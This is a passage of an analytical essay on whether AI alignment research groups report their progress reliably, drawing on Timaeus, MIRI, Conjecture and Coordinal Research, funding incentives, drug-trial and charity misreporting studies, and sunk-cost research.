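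This result supports a hypothesis claim. It also bears out a prediction in the 2024 proposal. At that time Timaeus had little experience with models above a few million parameters, but said it foresaw no fundamental obstacle to reaching billions. The result is further from supporting an alignment claim. Urdshals and colleagues offer a path towards measuring the limits of compression, but a security team worried about theft would still need to know what those limits are.

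The paper is also more cautious than the group's annual review. In the review, Timaeus wrote that scaling its techniques to billions of parameters had eliminated its main concerns about tractability. About eight months later, the paper, which three Timaeus leaders co-wrote, listed as its primary limitations that the estimates are sensitive to settings the researcher has to choose and that they probably differ from the true values. Both statements could be fair, since a method can be practical but imprecise. But a donor who read only the review would have been more confident in the method than a researcher who read the paper.

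Timaeus's deadline for demonstrating concrete safety improvements in frontier models passed around the beginning of 2026. The ICML paper on biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, may be the closest thing to such an improvement. Whether Timaeus met its goal depends on what "demonstrating" an improvement requires. If an AI company had to adopt the technique, Timaeus appears not to have met it, because the group's own leaders wrote in 2026 that no theory nonprofit had yet affected deep learning at frontier scale. They also described its applications as working at "billion-parameter scale", which suggests that Timaeus had not reached the tens of billions of parameters it had hoped for.

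They wrote this while announcing a new organisation, first called Sequent and now Resolution, which Timaeus has merged into. Resolution's founders argue that automating research takes engineering on a scale small nonprofits struggle to reach, and that separate theories need to fill one another's gaps. They say singular learning theory might show when to intervene in a model's training but can't show what behaviour to aim for. The earlier reports would have been more useful to readers if they had included this caveat.

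Manifund, an early funder of the group, suggests in *When you donate can matter more than where* that its regrantors might have cashed out at the merger if there were a market in charitable impact. But a merger, like later funding, is weak evidence that an alignment agenda worked, and the group still missed deadlines in 2025.

### MIRI's private research

MIRI, one of the oldest groups in the field, says it turned to alignment around 2003 and focused mainly on a new, engineering-heavy set of research directions from 2017 to 2020. The most ambitious of these was to find new foundations for AI that would be transparent and easier to align from the start, as an alternative to gradient descent, the method developers use to train today's neural networks.

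In November 2018, Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, announced that most of the institute's results would stay private unless someone made an explicit decision to release them. Soares was MIRI's executive director, and he wrote the post with other staff. He gave several reasons:

- Insights into alignment might also help people to build more powerful AI, and it is hard to predict which ones will.
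- Researchers had reported thinking more freely when they knew that nobody would publish their ideas.
- Writing up half-formed ideas takes time, and MIRI was in a hurry.
- Few outsiders seemed to get much use from the work at this stage anyway.

Soares acknowledged that the policy would make it harder for MIRI to recruit and to get useful criticism, and harder for prospective donors to know whether the work was worth supporting. He still expected it to speed up research significantly. He was also hopeful about the research. Nobody involved expected it to die soon, and some thought it might eventually open a way to attack the whole list of basic alignment problems. He admitted that the evidence for this was mostly abstract argument, with few concrete demonstrations.

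The next reports kept that tone. MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019) called 2018 a great year in which research had "continued apace". In December 2019 the institute reported "steady progress" but also disappointment at the concrete results so far. A year later, MIRI acknowledged in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that progress had been limited. Soares wrote that the private research he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) also told subscribers that the institute had made less concrete progress than expected and would scale down the effort.

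Soares didn't know whether the project had failed because of how MIRI carried it out, the difficulty of the subject, or a flaw in the theory. Some staff still had hope in the theory and tried to rescue the work. Like Redwood's classifier project, it failed without showing whether the underlying idea was wrong. Researchers can read what Redwood did and avoid the same mistakes, but hardly anyone outside MIRI knows what MIRI did, so a new group could spend three years on the same idea without realising it.

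In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI wrote that its top priority was now public communication and policy, though it would still support some technical research. Its leaders had grown more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful about an international agreement to halt frontier AI development. In 2018, Soares had written that MIRI's aim was research alone and that outreach was not its strength. The reversal rests on a view of the whole field and of how soon dangerous AI might arrive, so it isn't simply a verdict on the private project. MIRI had also scaled back its alignment research while it reconsidered its strategy in 2021 and 2022 (MIRI, 2024).

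### What can a report show when the work is private?

MIRI had announced beforehand that it would withhold good results as well as bad ones, so readers had little reason to treat a missing paper as a sign of failure, as the disclosure models would otherwise suggest. But the policy also hid any signs of success, and it would have been just as convenient for a group whose research was going badly, though nothing suggests that MIRI adopted it to hide poor progress.

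All that remained was the institute's word. How much should "steady progress" have moved a reader who knew nothing else? Suppose that this reader gave the project a 30% chance of being on course. A project on course would produce such a statement 90% of the time, and a failing one 60% of the time, because researchers often can't tell yet that they are failing. The chance that the project is on course is then

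(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 39%

These numbers are invented, but any reasonable ones would give a similar answer. A sincere statement of progress is weak evidence if the speaker would probably have made it whether or not the work was going well. The 2020 admission deserves more weight because a group whose project was going well would have almost no reason to announce that it had largely failed.

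Even a secretive group can publish some things that outsiders can check. In the same review that said research had continued apace, MIRI forecast that it would most likely make six to eight research hires by the end of 2019, a number anyone could check. MIRI also published its spending, slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020. Soares mentioned that MIRI had long-term models of which short-term feats would indicate progress. A group can publish a list of such feats, with dates, without revealing how it hopes to achieve them, and later report which ones it achieved.

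MIRI's researchers published a good deal over the same period, including a new mathematical framework for describing agents, but MIRI warned that its public research was unrepresentative of the whole. Donors had given MIRI roughly $6.4 million by that point in 2020, most of it from Open Philanthropy. The large funders may have learned more in private conversations than the public did. Small donors could judge the people, their past work and their honesty, but not the main project.

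When MIRI's secrecy policy began, Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quoted Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, who thought the policy would be useful if only because it would generate data about the consequences. It has generated rather little such data. Soares had predicted that the policy would speed up research, and two years later he gave slow progress as one of his reasons for losing hope. That counts somewhat against his prediction, but nobody knows how fast MIRI would have progressed if it had published its work, and the people best able to estimate this are those who chose secrecy.

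### Which cases are missing?

All three cases are public because the groups themselves corrected their earlier reports or said how the work ended. Redwood could have left its first post uncorrected, and MIRI could have dropped its private project without an announcement, which few outsiders would have noticed. Timaeus was under a little more pressure, since Manifund asks grantees to account for their results, but its final update came sixteen months after the promised date. This sample leaves out any group that overstated its progress and never mentioned the subject again.

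Published corrections can't show outsiders how often self-reports are wrong, because outsiders don't know what share of the errors gets corrected. If alignment groups publish 100 reports and later correct ten that overstated their results, those ten may be the only overstated reports, or there may be 50, of which the groups corrected one in five.

The direction of the errors is also weak evidence that groups are too optimistic. In all three cases the later account was less favorable than the earlier one, but a group that had been too pessimistic wouldn't need to issue a correction. It would publish its unexpected success, and nobody would go back to criticize the forecast.

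It is also hard to know how Redwood and Timaeus compare with other groups. People who correct themselves in public may have been more careful than average, in which case the typical report is worse than Redwood's. Or the two groups may have made unusually specific claims, which are easier to get wrong and harder to abandon, while a vaguer group might have said nothing definite enough to correct.

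A better sample would start from commitments instead of corrections. Someone could collect every report that alignment groups published in the first half of 2025, list each dated commitment, and find out what happened to it, whether or not the group mentioned it again. The survey should also count the reports with no dated commitments. Without such a survey, it would be a mistake to trust Redwood less than a group that has never corrected anything, because that group may not have looked for errors.

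## Does the need to raise money change what groups report?

Like Timaeus, other small groups have to plan research before they know whether they can pay for it, which gives them a reason to choose, polish and describe their work with the next donor in mind. Two alignment organisations, Conjecture and Coordinal Research, have written frankly about this pressure. Both describe their own experience, but the best measurements of similar pressures come from drug trials and charities' financial accounts.

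### How a short runway can shape a report

Larch's $600,000 grant lasts a year, at $50,000 a month. Suppose its main funder takes five months to decide on a new grant:

1. Larch has to apply by the end of month seven, or it may run out of money while it waits.
2. The application takes a month to write, so it can include only what Larch has found in the first six months.
3. If the funder refuses in month twelve, Larch has no time to apply elsewhere. With ten suitable funders, it could have applied to several at once. With one or two, it has to guess what their staff want to see.
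4. The same staff read Larch's public updates, so the mid-year update becomes a first draft of the application.

A one-year grant therefore gives Larch about six months to produce something worth showing, which can affect its choice of project. Suppose it has two options:

- A safe project has an 80% chance of giving a clear result within six months. Success would be worth 1 unit of progress on alignment.
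- A risky project has a 25% chance, but success would be worth 5 units.

The risky project is worth more on average, at 1.25 units against 0.8. But suppose the funder renews 90% of grants that produced a clear result and 30% of the others. Larch's chance of renewal is then 78% with the safe project and 45% with the risky one. If renewal is worth V units to Larch, the safe project is worth 0.8 + 0.78V in total and the risky one 1.25 + 0.45V. The safe project is therefore worth more to Larch whenever V is above about 1.4, which is only slightly more than the 1.25 units Larch could expect from another round of the risky project.

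Larch could make this choice without being greedy, because staying open may be the best thing it can do for alignment, given how the funder decides. Its report would be accurate, but readers wouldn't learn about the better project it never started.

The need for money can also lead groups to spend time polishing results instead of doing more research. Larch might spend a month turning its best result into an interactive demonstration instead of finding out why the detector fails on other models. The demonstration would be accurate, but readers would learn less from it than from the investigation.

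A group can also choose how to report its odds of success. Suppose Larch's four researchers put the chance that their agenda will work at 5%, 10%, 10% and 35%. In its application, Larch could truthfully give the average, 15%, or say that estimates within the team run as high as 35%.

Funders' choices can also make published reports overconfident, even when every group reports honestly. Suppose twenty groups have agendas that each have a 15% chance of working, but ten groups honestly estimate 5% and the other ten 25%. If a funder backs the ten with the highest estimates, every group that survives to publish an annual update will have overestimated its chances.

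### Conjecture's verdict on its first eight months

Conjecture started in March 2022 with three founders and five early employees. In a retrospective that November, it concluded that most of its efforts "have not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem". It held each line of work to a high standard, looking for results that obviously worked.

| Work | What came of it | Conjecture's own verdict |
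|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure for running and studying language models | A system it considered comparable to those of many large industry labs | Useful for research, but not progress on alignment in itself |
| Interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally | A paper proposing geometric regions called polytopes, instead of neurons, as a basic unit of networks | Negligible practical use so far |
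| Conceptual research | A popular post describing GPT-like models as simulators | More experienced researchers didn't find it helpful |
| Epistemology, here meaning how to approach alignment research | Posts on why alignment is hard and needs many approaches | Mostly pointed at the hard problem without making headway on it |
| Refine, an incubator for independent researchers | A pilot with five participants | Better at introducing people to the field than at producing new agendas |
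| A policy for handling dangerous information | A published policy, binding on all employees | No other organisation had publicly committed to a similar one |

One commenter thanked Conjecture for distinguishing shipping things it liked (the output claim) from making progress on alignment (the alignment claim).

According to the retrospective, Conjecture also concentrated its fundraising on the established alignment funders, which took much longer than it expected and used up senior staff's time. Worse, in its view, it spent a few months "over-optimizing our research to be legible to funders", which slowed the research. It had overestimated how much legibility and polish would help it raise money.

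Conjecture said that it had polished its work partly because it needed funding and partly because it didn't want to embarrass itself, so a group with ten years of funding might have made some of the same mistakes. It regretted the lost time, but it didn't say that it had misdescribed any results to please funders. It's also more comfortable for a research group to blame slow progress on presentation than on its research ideas, and nobody can know how those months would have gone without the fundraising.

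Conjecture judged its past work harshly but was more hopeful about its present work. It wrote that its interpretability team had learned more in the last two months than in the first six, and it was advertising more than nine jobs. Readers couldn't check how much the team had learned, though they could wait for the results Conjecture promised. They may also be more willing to trust a group that has just criticised itself.

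Conjecture decided to publish rougher work sooner and to rely more on products and venture capital. Publishing rougher work directly addresses the excess polish. The new funding sources mostly change the audience, since investors will want evidence of commercial demand. The commenter who had praised the retrospective worried that becoming profitable might take three to five years of concentrated effort, during which the organisation could lose its focus on alignment.

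### The founder who wished he had made up the numbers

Coordinal Research tried to build a platform that would run AI safety experiments automatically from a researcher's written instructions. In 2026 its founder announced that he was winding it down. He and a cofounder had spent much of the first half of 2025 applying for grants, without success. They raised $125,000 from an investor instead, through an agreement that could later convert into shares.

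He wrote that this had felt like a lot of money. But more than half of such a sum goes on computing and contractors, and the rest covers two San Francisco Bay Area salaries for at most six months. He called it hostile to put applicants through six-month grant cycles with no contact while they spend $5,000 a month of their savings. For nonprofits, he wrote, "there’s effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". He suspected that too small a grant could do more harm than good, by keeping a founder trying without enough money to succeed.

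One of his lessons was that he "should have played the game more". He had thought it meaningless to estimate how many basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) a project would take off the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. He had expected smart funders to see the argument for his platform without such an estimate. They didn't, and he was too proud to make up the numbers, though he added that he "probably should have".

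A commenter thought it would be a shame if he took away this lesson. The commenter wrote that a good reason for refusing, unrelated to ego, was that made-up numbers are arbitrary and nobody has reason to think they are precise enough to guide decisions.

The commenter is right about what a funder could learn from such a number, while the founder was writing about what wins a grant. If both are right, the applicants most willing to invent precise estimates will get more of the money. They needn't lie to do this, because nobody can disprove a statement that a project might reduce the risk by three basis points if the applicant calls it a rough guess.

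The founder's case gives only weak support for his lesson. In December 2025 he began talking to Coefficient Giving, which was interested in a budget for automating the replication of research. He asked for $1 million for one year. Coefficient Giving declined in April, citing insufficient research experience, which an invented estimate of impact wouldn't have fixed. Such an estimate might have helped with the earlier applications, but he doesn't say why those failed.

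He also wished he had produced results that outsiders could judge six to ten months sooner. His example was RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from the evaluation group METR. After he removed outliers, his system's average score rose from 0.547 to 1.624 in a month, for about $30,000 of computing. He wrote that such results help with fundraising. But a score raised by a month of work on the same seven tasks is weaker evidence of how the system would perform on other tasks. Conjecture thought it had put too much effort into legibility, while he thought he had put in too little, so the two accounts disagree about how much effort legibility is worth.

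This founder had an obvious reason to blame funders for his organisation's failure, but he also blamed himself at length. He had tried to do three jobs at once, built an interface that a friend couldn't work out how to use, and split with two cofounders. AI companies were also building some of the same features into their own products. More money might have helped with only some of these problems.

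### How concentrated is the money in 2026?

"Effectively one big funder" fairly describes the largest grants. Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution is about two and a half times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders proposed for all 115 grants in their main 2026 round, and more than twenty times what projects have received through Manifund this year. The money is for different purposes, and these figures don't show Coefficient Giving's share of all alignment funding. Still, a small group that loses Coefficient Giving's support would struggle to find another donor of that size.

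Large funders sometimes decide quickly. Resolution and Coefficient Giving went from their first conversation to a confirmed grant in six weeks. The founder of Coordinal Research asked for less than 1% as much and waited about four months for a refusal. Resolution's founders already had a research record that a funder could look up. The pressure to impress through reports probably falls hardest on unknown groups, because funders have less other evidence to judge them by.

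The structure of a grant also affects what a group gains by claiming success. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only initial funder, and none of the announced conditions on its grant requires Resolution to claim that alignment is closer. But Resolution plans to raise larger sums from several sources once it has demonstrated success with partly automated research. When it seeks that money, it will have the usual fundraising incentive to describe its results as a success.

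Resolution will also give some of the money away, partly to other alignment researchers. A small group might then report to an organisation that is its donor, its colleague and its competitor for staff. Resolution expects that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's planned IPO may bring enormous new sums into philanthropy. This could make groups less dependent on one funder, but it might also make some more cautious about criticising the companies the money came from.

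### What sponsorship does to drug trials

Medical researchers have studied the influence of funding for decades. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) reviewed 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

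| Outcome | Risk ratio, industry against other sponsors (95% confidence interval) | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable result on whether the product works | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusion | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 |
| Conclusion agrees with the study's results | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that favourable results were 27% more common in the industry-sponsored studies. If half of the other studies favoured the product, about 64% of the industry-sponsored ones would. If conclusions matched results in 90% of the other studies, they would match in about 75% of the industry-sponsored ones. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

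Lundh and colleagues found no difference between industry-sponsored and other studies in how well they randomised patients, followed them up or avoided selective reporting of outcomes. The industry-sponsored studies did slightly better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment). Lundh and colleagues infer an industry bias that the standard checks don't detect. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* suggests that the bias may come from how researchers frame the question, carry out the study and report it. A company could test its drug against a weak competitor. Larch could similarly test its detector on the models where it seemed most likely to work, and a reviewer who checked each experiment would find nothing wrong.

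The difference in conclusions is also a reminder that a group can publish its results and still frame them favourably. But we can't assume these effects are the same size in alignment. A drug company profits if doctors prescribe its product, whereas a philanthropist gains only what everyone else does if Larch's detector succeeds. Larch is more like the drug company, because it tests its own idea and needs the idea to look good. Companies may also choose to sponsor trials of drugs they have good reason to expect will work, so some of the difference may not be bias.

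### Charities that raise money for nothing

US charities depend on donors who can't see most of their work. Their public tax filing, Form 990, divides their spending into programmes, administration and fundraising. Donors and rating agencies prefer charities that spend most of their money on programmes. CFO (2007), a magazine for finance executives, reported on a study in which 37% of nonprofits that had raised at least $50,000 claimed to have spent nothing on raising it.

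Krishnan, Yetman and Yetman (2006), in *Expense misreporting in nonprofit organizations*, investigated whether zero fundraising costs on charities' tax returns were errors and whether incentives helped explain them. Michelle Yetman later described the method to Byrne (2024), in *Thought Leadership At UC-Davis Graduate School Of Management*. The team looked for signs of fundraising on charities' websites and compared the tax returns with audited accounts where it could get them. The audited accounts often showed fundraising costs that the returns had left out.

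Krishnan and colleagues built two measures of how much managers stood to gain by understating fundraising costs, based on earlier findings that both donations and managers' pay are associated with the expenses a charity reports. Misreporting was more likely when managers had more to gain, and less likely when the charity used an outside accountant.

A small misstatement can make a charity look much more efficient. In *Misreporting Fundraising*, Keating, Parsons and Roberts (2006) imagine a charity that spends $60,000 on programmes, $10,000 on administration and $20,000 on fundraising. It then hires a telemarketing firm, which collects $25,000, keeps $18,750 and passes on $6,250 for programmes. Correct accounts would show 58% of spending going to programmes. If the charity records only the $6,250 it received, the figure is 69%.

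Keating and colleagues matched state records of telemarketing campaigns with the charities' returns, so they knew every charity in their sample had raised funds. Even so, 16% of the annual returns in their larger sample showed no fundraising costs, and another 20% appeared to understate them.

They blamed at least part of this on poor accounting skills, partly because small charities were more likely to get it wrong. An accountant told CFO that at many charities she trains the receptionist to do the books. *Financially supported nonprofits and IRS Form 990 expense reporting* (Allen, Corradino and McAllister, 2024) examined another possible explanation, that a related organisation supports the charity and bears the cost. The incentive may have as much to do with salaries as with donations. UT Austin's *Manager Pay Level Drives Misreporting of Nonprofit Financial Performance* (2020) presents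 research by Chan and Zhang that linked misreporting to managers' pay.

The evidence from charities suggests that a worthy mission doesn't stop people from misreporting a figure when money depends on it. Alignment groups also depend on donors, but their research progress is very different from fundraising costs. Accounting rules define the right figure for those costs, whereas nobody can look up how much closer Larch has brought alignment. Alignment funders also don't appear to choose grants mainly by the share of money spent on programmes.

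The cost of writing grant proposals is one closer parallel. Relief International, a disaster charity, told CFO that it had counted this cost under programmes or administration, depending on the usual job of whoever wrote the proposal. Larch's researchers could just as easily count two months spent writing applications as research.

### What pushes groups towards candour?

Large alignment funders can interview the team and ask for unpublished results, so they don't have to rely on public reports. If a funder will recognise an exaggeration, it won't help Larch win its next grant, though it may still impress a small donor or a job candidate.

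Funders also deal with the same groups repeatedly. Suppose Larch could raise its chance of the next grant by 15 percentage points by exaggerating its results, but would lose two later grants if the funder found out. On average, exaggerating would then lose Larch more grants than it gained if the chance of discovery were above 7.5%. The chance might easily be that high for a claim about a detector's accuracy, but for a claim that alignment is closer, it may be almost zero within a few years. A group with three months of funding left may also care little about later grants, because without the next one it will close before it can apply for them.

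Concentrated funding could improve reporting. Yetman and Yetman (2004), in *The Effects of Governance on the Financial Reporting Quality of Nonprofit Organizations*, point out that scattered donors have little influence when they threaten to withhold money, whereas large funders often have a contractual right to monitor a charity. In US data from 1985 to 2000, charities with government grants or money from federated fundraisers such as United Way were less likely to report zero administrative costs, a figure that is rarely accurate because almost every charity has some. This suggests that one attentive funder might get more accurate reports than many small donors would, but it is only a correlation, and well-run charities may find it easier to get such funding.

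It is less clear whether donors reward candour. *Spreading the News*, a study of charities that disclosed a fraud or theft, found that donations fell afterwards. They fell further when the charity's disclosure wasn't transparent, but only if the news media had covered the case. Candour about a failure donors would hear of anyway may therefore be less risky than volunteering one nobody else knows about.

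Donors often don't notice what is missing. *Does Mandatory Disclosure Matter?* found that donors penalised high fundraising costs once the figures were public, but didn't draw the right conclusions when the figures were absent. Jacobs and Marudas, in *Quality of financial disclosures of nonprofit organizations that report zero fundraising expense*, analysed 8,700 observations from 2000 and 2001. Overall, when charities implausibly reported zero fundraising expense, donors responded to their efficiency figures about as strongly as to those of other charities. Only in education did donors seem to trust such charities less. Small donors on Manifund probably resemble the donors in these studies more than professional grant-makers do.

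The two candid alignment reports don't settle whether the need to raise money changes what groups report. Commenters praised both, but that doesn't mean funders would reward such candour. Both organisations were also relying less on philanthropists by then, as Conjecture had decided to pursue venture capital and Coordinal Research was closing. A group with a grant renewal due next month would need more courage to write that most of its work had made no meaningful progress.

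### Bad news about the problem can be good for fundraising

A group usually gains by making its own work look successful, but it can also gain by making alignment look hard. A donor might value a grant by multiplying what is at stake by the chance that the group will help. If Larch persuades a donor that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10% rather than 5%, a grant to Larch looks twice as valuable, even though the donor has learned nothing new about Larch's detector.

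A group can be pessimistic about both its own progress and the problem in the same report. Conjecture judged its own progress severely, and also wrote that alignment research had to move significantly faster than traditional science and was badly underfunded compared with work on making AI more capable. Resolution warns in its announcement that superintelligence might arrive in the next few years while rigorous safety research proceeds at academic speed, and it invites researchers to apply for jobs. These warnings may be sincere and correct, but pessimism about the problem isn't a sign of candour about the group. Calling alignment very hard gives donors a reason to fund more work, whereas MIRI gave them a reason to doubt its work when it admitted that its own private research had largely failed.

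Pessimism helps a group raise money only up to a point, because a donor who thinks no research can succeed in time will fund something else. A group can probably raise money most easily by arguing that the problem is severe and neglected, and that its own approach is promising. Nobody seems to have measured whether reports that argue this attract more money.

Funders can reduce the pressure to claim success by funding negative results too. Resolution's grant covers the search for obstacles to alignment, so its researchers can report that an approach has failed and still have done what they promised. But they could also describe almost any outcome as a success, including three years in which nothing worked, unless they have said beforehand how they would distinguish finding an obstacle from getting stuck.

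## Does past investment make groups overrate their own agendas?

A group that has spent three years on an approach may struggle to tell whether a setback can be overcome or means the approach won't work. Sunk-cost reasoning and escalation of commitment, two habits psychologists have studied, could distort its judgement. In escalation of commitment, people respond to bad news about a course of action by putting more into it, especially if they chose it themselves.

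Either habit could make a sincere report too hopeful. But most of the evidence comes from people's decisions about imaginary companies, theatre tickets and lotteries, and nobody seems to have measured either habit in alignment groups.

### Theatre tickets and an imaginary plane

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) asked 240 business students to play an executive at a struggling company. Some chose which of two product lines would get extra research money, while others were told that someone else had chosen. All of them then saw five years of results, in which the chosen line had done either well or badly, and divided a new budget between the two lines. Students gave the chosen line the most money when they had picked it themselves and it had done badly.

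Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, tested the sunk cost effect with real money. They sold season tickets for a university theatre to 60 people, who were randomly assigned to pay the full price of $15 or get a discount of $2 or $7. In the first half of the season, those who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. The difference disappeared in the second half. The result is rather fragile, because only 54 buyers remained in the analysis and the first-half differences were significant only in one-tailed tests, which look for an effect in one direction.

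Arkes and Blumer got much larger effects from a questionnaire about an airline developing a plane invisible to radar. A rival had just launched a faster and cheaper one, and respondents had to decide whether the airline should spend its last $1 million of research funds on its own plane.

| Version of the question | Respondents who would spend the money |
|---|---|
| The respondent is president, and the $10 million project is 90% complete | 41 of 48 (85%) |
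| The respondent is president, and nobody has started the project | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| The respondent is an outsider, and the project is 90% complete | 37 of 58 (64%) |
| The respondent is an outsider, and nobody has started the project | 2 of 37 (5%) |

Other students estimated the plane's chance of financial success. The average was 41% when the project was nearly complete and 34% when nobody had started it. This result is the most relevant to self-reports, because readers of Larch's update see Larch's opinion of its own chances. Arkes and Blumer couldn't tell whether the higher estimate led people to continue or deciding to continue led them to raise their estimate.

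Critics later pointed out that scenarios like this one mix up the money spent with how close the project is to completion. A plane that is 90% built has probably passed some technical tests, so a few of those seven percentage points may be reasonable. The choice of the 85% who would carry on is harder to justify because the rival's plane is better.

Knowing about sunk costs doesn't seem to help much. Arkes and Blumer asked students to choose between a $100 ski trip and a $50 trip they expected to enjoy more, when they had already paid for both. In an economics class that had covered sunk costs that term, 20 of 61 chose the $100 trip, compared with 22 of 61 psychology students who had never studied economics.

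### Do these effects hold up?

Sleesman and colleagues' 2012 meta-analysis examines what makes people more likely to escalate their commitment, drawing on research that found such escalation in personal, business, political and gambling decisions. Roth and colleagues' 2015 meta-analysis treats decisions about whether to continue a project as a separate branch of sunk-cost research. Alignment groups face this kind of decision, so the plane example is a closer comparison than the theatre ticket example. But a meta-analysis of published studies will exaggerate an effect if researchers publish mainly the studies that find it.

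Attempts to repeat Staw's experiment have had mixed results. In *Economics and Business Review* (2021), Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers reported that 365 Polish-speaking participants put more money into whichever product line was doing better. Whether participants had made the first decision themselves made no detectable difference. The sample was 50% larger than Staw's and gave the study an 80% chance of detecting a fairly small effect. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an online record of replications, lists this failure and one mixed result. A preregistered attempt, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support.

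Staw asked the students who made the first decision to justify it briefly in writing, but Białek and colleagues left that step out of their Polish replication. The omitted step is the part of the experiment that most resembles the situation of alignment groups, which regularly justify their agendas in writing, often in public.

Experiments with real stakes suggest that the sunk cost effect exists but that most people resist it. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) had participants work to earn a lottery ticket, then offered to swap it for a strictly better one. Of the participants, 23% kept the worse ticket. The endowment effect, people's tendency to overvalue what they own, explained only about a third of this.

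Escalation may also be temporary. McCain (1986) pointed out that earlier studies had produced little evidence that it persists over repeated investments. If it does fade, an alignment group's least reliable report may be the one it writes just after its first serious disappointment. People who escalate also do not necessarily avoid bad news. In three experiments, Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012) found that people responsible for a failed decision searched for information no more selectively than others did. A group could therefore read all the criticism of its agenda and still give it too little weight.

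People may also reward persistence. Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, in *Staying the Course*, found that observers entrusted 29% more money to decision makers who had escalated their commitment. A researcher with no attachment to the money already spent may therefore keep going after a failure to protect a reputation for reliability.

### When is it right to carry on?

Most research that eventually succeeds goes through a period when continuing it might look to an outsider like the sunk-cost fallacy. By the end of its first year, Larch has a software library, a set of test models and four people who know how to use them. These make the next experiment cheaper and more likely to work. When Larch decides whether to continue, it should take them into account but ignore the $600,000 it spent on them.

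Past investment can also be evidence about an idea's value. If a team chose its agenda carefully and has since forgotten some of its reasons, its willingness to commit three years suggests that those reasons were good. But the original commitment doesn't reflect anything the team has learned since.

The essayist Gwern, in *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, goes further and doubts that the bias does much harm. A commenter in *Is Sunk Cost Fallacy a Fallacy*, an online discussion of the argument, objected that a study Gwern cited on shared responsibility found the opposite of what Gwern said. The mixed replications still give Gwern's doubts some support. Groups can also abandon a promising project too early. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, in experiments with innovation managers, distinguish this mistake from persisting with a failing project. Donors who treat all persistence as irrational would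 push groups towards giving up too early.

A fairer test is to ask: **would a new team that inherited the group's skills, tools and partial results, but not its history, choose this agenda?**

Suppose that success would be equally valuable for each of Larch's options:

| Option | Further cost | Chance of success | Chance per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue with the detector, using the existing tools | $300,000 | 10% | 3.3% |
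| Start a different agenda from nothing | $600,000 | 15% | 2.5% |
| Start the different agenda, reusing some of the tools | $400,000 | 15% | 3.8% |

Larch should continue if its tools are useless for anything else, and switch if it can reuse some of them. The $600,000 doesn't appear in the table. A group that defends its agenda by citing its experience should therefore also say how much that experience would be worth elsewhere.

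Barton, Duchon and Dunegan ran a test in a working organisation and found conditional support for having someone new make later decisions instead of whoever made the first one. But other people's investments can bias newcomers too. In the plane experiment, 64% of the outsiders wanted to finish a project they hadn't started. If Larch asks an outside researcher to apply the test, it should describe the tools and results without saying how long they took or what they cost.

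### The most hopeful person founds the group

A founder can be overconfident before spending anything. Suppose an agenda has a 10% chance of working, and ten researchers independently make estimates of that chance that are right on average. The researcher with the highest estimate is the most likely to leave a job and start a group, and that estimate is probably too high.

The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The founder's expected estimate is therefore

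10% + 1.54 × 5% = 17.7%

or about 18%. The more people consider the idea, the more the most hopeful of them overestimates it:

| People who consider the agenda | Standard deviations above the mean | Expected highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 13% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 16% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 18% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 23% |

Economists call a version of this the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction tends to be whoever most overestimated the prize. The effect is smaller if the ten people make the same mistakes, perhaps because they read the same blog posts. If shared mistakes accounted for half the variance in their errors, the highest estimate would average about 15%. The effect could also disappear if the founder is more hopeful because they know something the others don't, which is quite possible after years of thinking about the idea.

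Selection continues after the group forms. Researchers who find the agenda plausible apply for its jobs, and those who lose faith in it tend to leave, so agreement within the team is weaker evidence than it seems. The new-team test doesn't remove this bias if the new team consists of volunteers. The most useful people to ask are those who considered the agenda and turned it down. In the example, averaging all ten estimates would reduce the standard error from 5 points for a single estimate to about 1.6.

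Dated estimates of an agenda's chance of success could help separate selection from sunk-cost reasoning. A founder who starts at 18% and drops to 9% after several failures was probably too hopeful at first but is responding to evidence. If the estimate stays at 18% after the same failures, selection alone can't explain it. The founder may be reasoning from sunk costs, or may have learned something that makes the failures less important, in which case they should be able to say what it was.

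### What might show up in a report?

Readers can't observe a group's motives, but they can look for three signs that it is protecting an agenda. Each also has an innocent explanation.

- **The success criteria change after the result.** Larch set out to detect lies in six models, succeeded in two, and now says its aim was to show that detection is possible in principle. It may have learned that the original target was a poor measure, as researchers often do. If so, it can report the result against both the old target and the new one, and explain why it changed.
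- **The group counts effort as progress.** Larch writes that it ran 400 experiments and rewrote its library twice. Donors do need to know how a group spent their money, so these facts belong in a report. They become misleading when they appear as evidence that the agenda is working, and Conjecture has warned against measuring progress by effort.
- **The group redescribes failures as learning.** Larch says the four failed models "taught us a great deal about deception". That may be true, since a clear negative result can be worth more than a minor success. A real lesson should change something, such as which model Larch tests next or how likely it thinks the agenda is to work. An uninformative null may teach it very little.

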